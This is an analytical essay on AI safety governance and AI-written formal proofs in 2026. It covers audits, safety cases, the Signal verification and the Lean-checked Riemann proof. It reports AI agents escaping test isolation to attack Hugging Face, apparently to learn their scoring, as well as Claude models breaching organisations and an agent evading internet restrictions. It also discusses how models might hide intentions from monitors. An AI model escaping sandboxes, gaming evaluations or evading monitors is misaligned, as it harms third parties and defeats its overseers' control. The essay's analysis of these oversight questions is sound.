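In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. These agents can run programs and use other tools by themselves. They were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

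Anthropic had a similar problem. The company said its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and it blamed misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on separate runs being unable to cooperate, but hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had just cooperated. Those agents were not the debate-trained assistant that the sketch describes, and their tests did not run in a sealed data centre.

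OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and tightening isolation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes new monitors that inspect the model's internal activity as it works and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alarm about a likely serious breach is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

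About a month later, another agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again.

A formal guarantee for the isolating software might not have prevented all of this. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests, at least, is the kind of fault people have found where the verified part of a system meets something the proof leaves out. A proof that also covered the configuration could help, but someone would have to update it as engineers changed the network.

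Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. It also reported that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into AI companies' safety practices, an inquiry that had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

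This answers part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, since it moves the argument to a stage when developers can still change the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and stop rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, because the model might otherwise learn to write whatever earns a high score.

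Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for training frontier AI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could stop the training. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that the reviewers would include the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the training would pause automatically.

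The veto gives real power, and the automatic pause works even if a manager does not want to act. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish training the model. Moving the Nimrod's safety case into the Ministry of Defence had the same weakness. thezvi wrote that the plan might not be enough, but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses its strongest models to look for ways out of that isolation.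 It says the Hugging Face attack showed why isolation alone is not enough, so it relies on several layers of protection.

Layers of protection, like an aircraft's hydraulic systems, help most when they fail for different reasons. Isolation and monitoring could fail together, because a model capable enough to escape isolation may also be better at hiding its intentions from monitors, for example by leaving them out of its written reasoning.

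### Who checks the company

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's internal review is any good unless someone independent can examine it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules to replace a system in which AI companies largely set their own. He wants states to fill the gap until Congress acts, and he endorsed two California bills about outside checks that were awaiting the governor's decision.

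SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would complement it by requiring AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. OpenAI supported Illinois's frontier-safety bill, SB 315, and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a designated body had certified their models. If that body accepted proofs as evidence, the protection would have indirectly rewarded formal proof. Lehane mentions no such protection in his summary of the bill that reached the governor, and he doesn't discuss formal proof in connection with any of the bills.

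He also doesn't say who would pay the assessors. Companies paid TRUSTe to certify their websites, and Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA, so formal independence may not be enough. Access is another difficulty. OpenAI would prefer national rules, partly so that the government can decide how assessors should handle highly sensitive information. An assessor who sees only finished test reports could miss the kind of problem that METR found by investigating what the agents had done.

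Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, could see more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Like the engineers who checked Boeing's aircraft, these evaluators would need to be able to raise concerns without risking their jobs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which relies on companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A company could comply while choosing its own auditor and limiting what the auditor saw, which would give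 outsiders little reason for confidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

The companies also have trouble trusting one another. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on AI capabilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit.

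OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Limits defined this way are as precise as a specification, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figures it published, because they came from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

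### Certificates and polls

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out priorities for safety research in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that doubts about whether AI agents are reliable and secure are already holding back adoption. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. One of their priorities is finding ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because developers increasingly rely on such supervising systems for their own safety work.

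Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification as an incentive. They argue that a company that spends heavily on safety can't prove it to customers, who hear similar promises from everyone and discount them all. Publishing a model's weaknesses can put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals say nothing. They cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73 per cent thought that companies with more responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

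Their certificate would depend on what a system does in use, including its benefits, and not only on how carefully the company built it. This approach works well for common harms, such as bad advice or unfair decisions, because evidence builds up quickly. It works much less well for rare disasters, which happen too seldom to provide enough evidence, just as a few decades of operation can't confirm a reactor's calculated accident rate. For the worst risks, a certificate would still have to rely on tests, arguments and perhaps proofs.

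The public had little confidence in AI companies even before the summer of 2026. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of Americans, and 55 per cent of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the same research, 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a separate global survey, fewer than half of respondents said they trusted AI systems.

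These surveys came before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether it lowered trust further. Confidence was already so low that a new poll might show only a small change. As with nuclear power, people's reactions probably also depend on what they already thought of the industry. The effect on institutions is clearer so far. Within three months of the attack, OpenAI had asked for mandatory regulation and endorsed some state bills it had previously declined to support.

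## Proofs written by AI and who can check them, 2025 to 2026

AI companies struggled to produce convincing evidence about their own models, but the models were getting better at writing proofs about other subjects. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that the journal Nature described in November 2025, had performed at silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A year later, AI systems had written proofs about the code that encrypts Signal messages and about the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

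### Why proofs became cheaper

These systems separate the search for a proof from the checking of it, much as Cambridge's HOL did in the 1980s. An AI system writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step, accepts or rejects it. If the proof fails, the AI system can try again, thousands of times if needed. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, call this a natural fit for AI. Language models make many confident mistakes, which would be a serious fault in an adviser but do little harm here because the kernel rejects them.

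The arrangement makes the kernel's correctness more important. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug instead of a proof, as happened with the Collatz "disproof" in July 2026.

AI can make formal proofs much faster to produce. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for financial contracts that run as programs. With Claude's help he produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That would make him four or five times faster, though nobody repeated the work without it to compare. He still had to find the new proof strategies himself.

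*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents moved the CompCert compiler and its proofs into Lean in six weeks. Xavier Leroy had needed about three person-years for the original, but the agents had his finished proof to work from.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of 16,700 lines of code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The work took 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of code, a ratio that would once have ruled out most projects. AI agents wrote the proofs by themselves. They also helped translate cryptographic standards into formal specifications, but experts still had to design and review those specifications.

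### What DeepMind proved about Signal

Signal is a messaging app whose encryption is meant to let only the sender and the recipient read a message. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented a proof about libsignal, the library that handles this encryption. DeepMind's agents wrote the proof in four weeks with a system called AlphaProof Code.

The proof covers two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a first secret even when one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so that someone who steals a key cannot read everything before and after the theft. According to Libnanews (2026), DeepMind's researchers proved confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain thefts.

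According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote and audited the proofs, and flagged about 1 per cent of the material for people to recheck.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first described in Lean what each instruction of an Arm processor does, how its memory works, and how Linux runs programs. About 1.2 million lines of proof cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program meets the specification. Because the proof is about the compiled program, a compiler error cannot invalidate it.

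Researchers had verified parts of Signal before. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) analysed the design of the key-changing mechanism, not the code. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the verification company Cryspen describes proofs about code, but only for the core of one new component. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal's earlier verification work helped DeepMind go faster, so the four-week figure leaves out some of the effort. DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost.

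The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still more than three times the length of the C code that seL4's proof covers. The proof also does not cover the low-level cryptographic routines. It assumes that each one satisfies a contract stating what the routine does when other code calls it.

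To test the specifications, the researchers put two faults that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This shows that the specifications are not so weak that any program would pass, as one check in the Chapar prototype was. But the researchers tested only two faults, both of which they already knew about, and the test cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to specify.

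### From a library to "Signal is safe"

Tom's Hardware reported that the method could verify computer code from end to end, "meaning Signal is safe". Only near the end does the article explain that the proof probably would not catch a version of the app that someone had altered to copy messages, so a reader who stopped after the second paragraph would have missed the correction. The article also calls earlier verified programs "bulletproof" and says seL4's proof took twenty years of work, when it took about 20 person-years.

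ETV Bharat's headline extended the result to WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol. The proof covers one library, compiled for Linux on one family of processors, so it does not cover even Signal on an iPhone, which does not run Linux. Extending the proof to WhatsApp, another company's app, would require evidence that it uses the same code in the same way.

A private conversation can leak in many ways that have nothing to do with the library. In March 2025, a senior American official accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. The journalist received every message even though the encryption worked correctly.

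The people selling the VIPER chip gave customers a false account of its proof. Here, the researchers stated the limits of their work and published their specifications and proofs, and most of the exaggeration came from reporters summarizing 26,000 lines in a sentence. The effect on ordinary users may be similar. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, was more precise than those reports, telling ETV Bharat that the work gave the company greater confidence in "our code's privacy guarantees".

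### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of ½. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers departs from its average trend. There are infinitely many of them, so checking them one by one could never prove the hypothesis.

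Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading the Lean at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics Claude had used.

The next day, Lean FRO and the organisation behind Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the volunteers checked that the problem was stated correctly, the code compiled, the theorem Alpöge proved was the one they expected, and the proof was valid.

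People had to do the first check by reading. It helped that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's version.

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code. This matters because Lean is also a general programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) had warned that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project could compromise its verification.

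Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. He also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption. Some of his complete rechecks were still running on 22 November.

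### What a second checker adds

Different people have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment are a reason for some caution, but everyone would be misled only if all the checkers accepted the same false step.

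Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs protect against programming mistakes in the checkers. They give less protection against a contradiction in Lean's logic, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have other reasons to trust Lean's logic, which is close to the standard foundations of their subject.

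None of these tools can check whether the theorem is the right one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* states that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The proof could also be wrong if the theorem was misstated. That was unlikely in this case because people had studied the statement separately, but for software it may be the most likely kind of error.

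### Did anyone need to read it?

The Riemann proof is the best evidence so far against the strong form of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 argument that people believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read it, explained it and used it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 per cent while nobody fully understood it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

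Belief still depended on other people. Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code within about a day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). They did so because the problem is famous, and most mathematicians already thought the hypothesis was true. Few proofs about software would have either advantage.

The rest of the process that De Millo and colleagues described also began quickly. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again with Claude's help. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version the next day. He is also writing an explanation for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November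 and still lacked several steps. People can shorten a proof like this with little risk, because the checkers will reject a version that no longer works.

Alpöge wrote that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure until he explained on 23 November that it was a joke. Reporters had to rely on him for the proof's length in English, although anyone with enough computing power could recheck the proof itself.

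Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews recorded before the announcement, in which Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as whether it is, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

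A software buyer can usually do without that kind of understanding. If its braking program is correct, an airline doesn't need to know why, but it does need somebody to understand what "correct" means in the theorem.

### What people still have to read

| | Riemann Hypothesis | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof at first release | 17.4 million | 6.5 million |
| What people must read | A short statement and the definitions behind it | About 26,000 lines |
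| Who wrote it | Mathematicians, before the proof existed | DeepMind's researchers with AI models, and experts reviewed it |
| What else must be true | Nothing outside mathematics | The processor, the operating system and the cryptographic routines behave as assumed |

Definitions are easy to overlook because a theorem may look right to someone who hasn't checked them. In May 2025, González told a Lean forum that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry" (González 2025, *MENTA v6*). In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing proof, so he was claiming that the proof had no gaps. Five minutes later another user, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line in the code that labelled the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. If a placeholder always returned 1, for example, it would have no zeros, so any claim about where its zeros lie would be true and Lean's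 kernel would accept a proof of it.

The way Lean runs a long calculation can also add assumptions to a proof. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, a 2026 paper, depends on calculations that Lean accepts from compiled programs without checking them in its kernel, so its proof also relies on two compilers. Lean finds such a program by name and does not check that it matches the current definition. The researchers got Lean to accept a proof of a contradiction by leaving an out-of-date program in place. Mathlib refuses proofs that use this shortcut, but someone who hears only that "Lean checked it" can't tell whether a proof uses it.

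Whether the running software matches the verified source code needs checking too. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about a widely used compression library. An attacker had earlier planted a back door in the library's releases by tampering with the release and build process. Proofs that the source code handles memory safely would not have stopped that attack, because the software users received did not match the source code.

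### Helping the readers

In the compression project, agents may suggest a change to a specification, but a person must approve it before the agents update the other proofs to match. This prevents an agent from making a hard theorem easier without anyone noticing. It works only if the person understands the change, which gets harder as agents propose more. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, a mathematics paper from November 2026, was produced with a similar division of work. AI agents found and formalised the proofs, while the author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements.

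Other tools guard against changes to a theorem statement after people have agreed on it. SafeVerify, listed in Lean's package index Reservoir, compares a submitted proof with a separate file of the theorems it is supposed to prove. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to two parties who need not trust each other. One publishes the problem with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The other submits a proof, and an agreed version of the checker tests it against that exact problem.

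A regulator could use this procedure to accept proofs from any company, whatever AI system wrote them, and could rerun the check years later. But the regulator would first have to write the specification, and a company that knows its product better would probably want to help.

Organisations also use different proof systems, so a buyer may not be able to check a supplier's proof with its own tools. CompCert's move into Lean suggests that agents can translate even large proofs. The buyer wouldn't have to trust the translated proof, because its kernel would check it. But someone would have to confirm that the translated theorem meant the same thing as the original.

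These readers will become scarcer as proofs become easier to produce and more numerous. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that start-ups such as &Truth hope to cut the time needed to verify software from years of expert work to hours or days, but that someone must first specify how each application should behave. DeepMind's researchers reached the same conclusion from their work on Signal, writing that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

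### Proofs by a model and proofs about a model

Proving that software is correct is different from proving how a large AI model will behave. Libsignal has a precise job, and each of its instructions has a defined effect that a proof can follow. Engineers could also prove that the software running an AI model multiplies the model's billions of numbers correctly. That would not show whether the model's answers were honest or safe, because training set those numbers and nobody has a precise specification of an honest answer. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't show whether Claude is honest or safe either, because the kernel would have accepted the same lines from any source, including a model trying to deceive its users.

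Researchers can instead prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, and ARIA now hopes to make similar work cheaper. *PerMIT* (2026) does this for the memory that an AI agent keeps between tasks, which an attacker might try to corrupt. Its main theorems about the memory's integrity hold for any strategy the agent follows and any attack someone chooses, so they don't require predicting what the model will do. They cover a system with one user, but not the version in which many users share information. They also don't rule out dangerous advice, which an agent can give even when its memory is uncorrupted.
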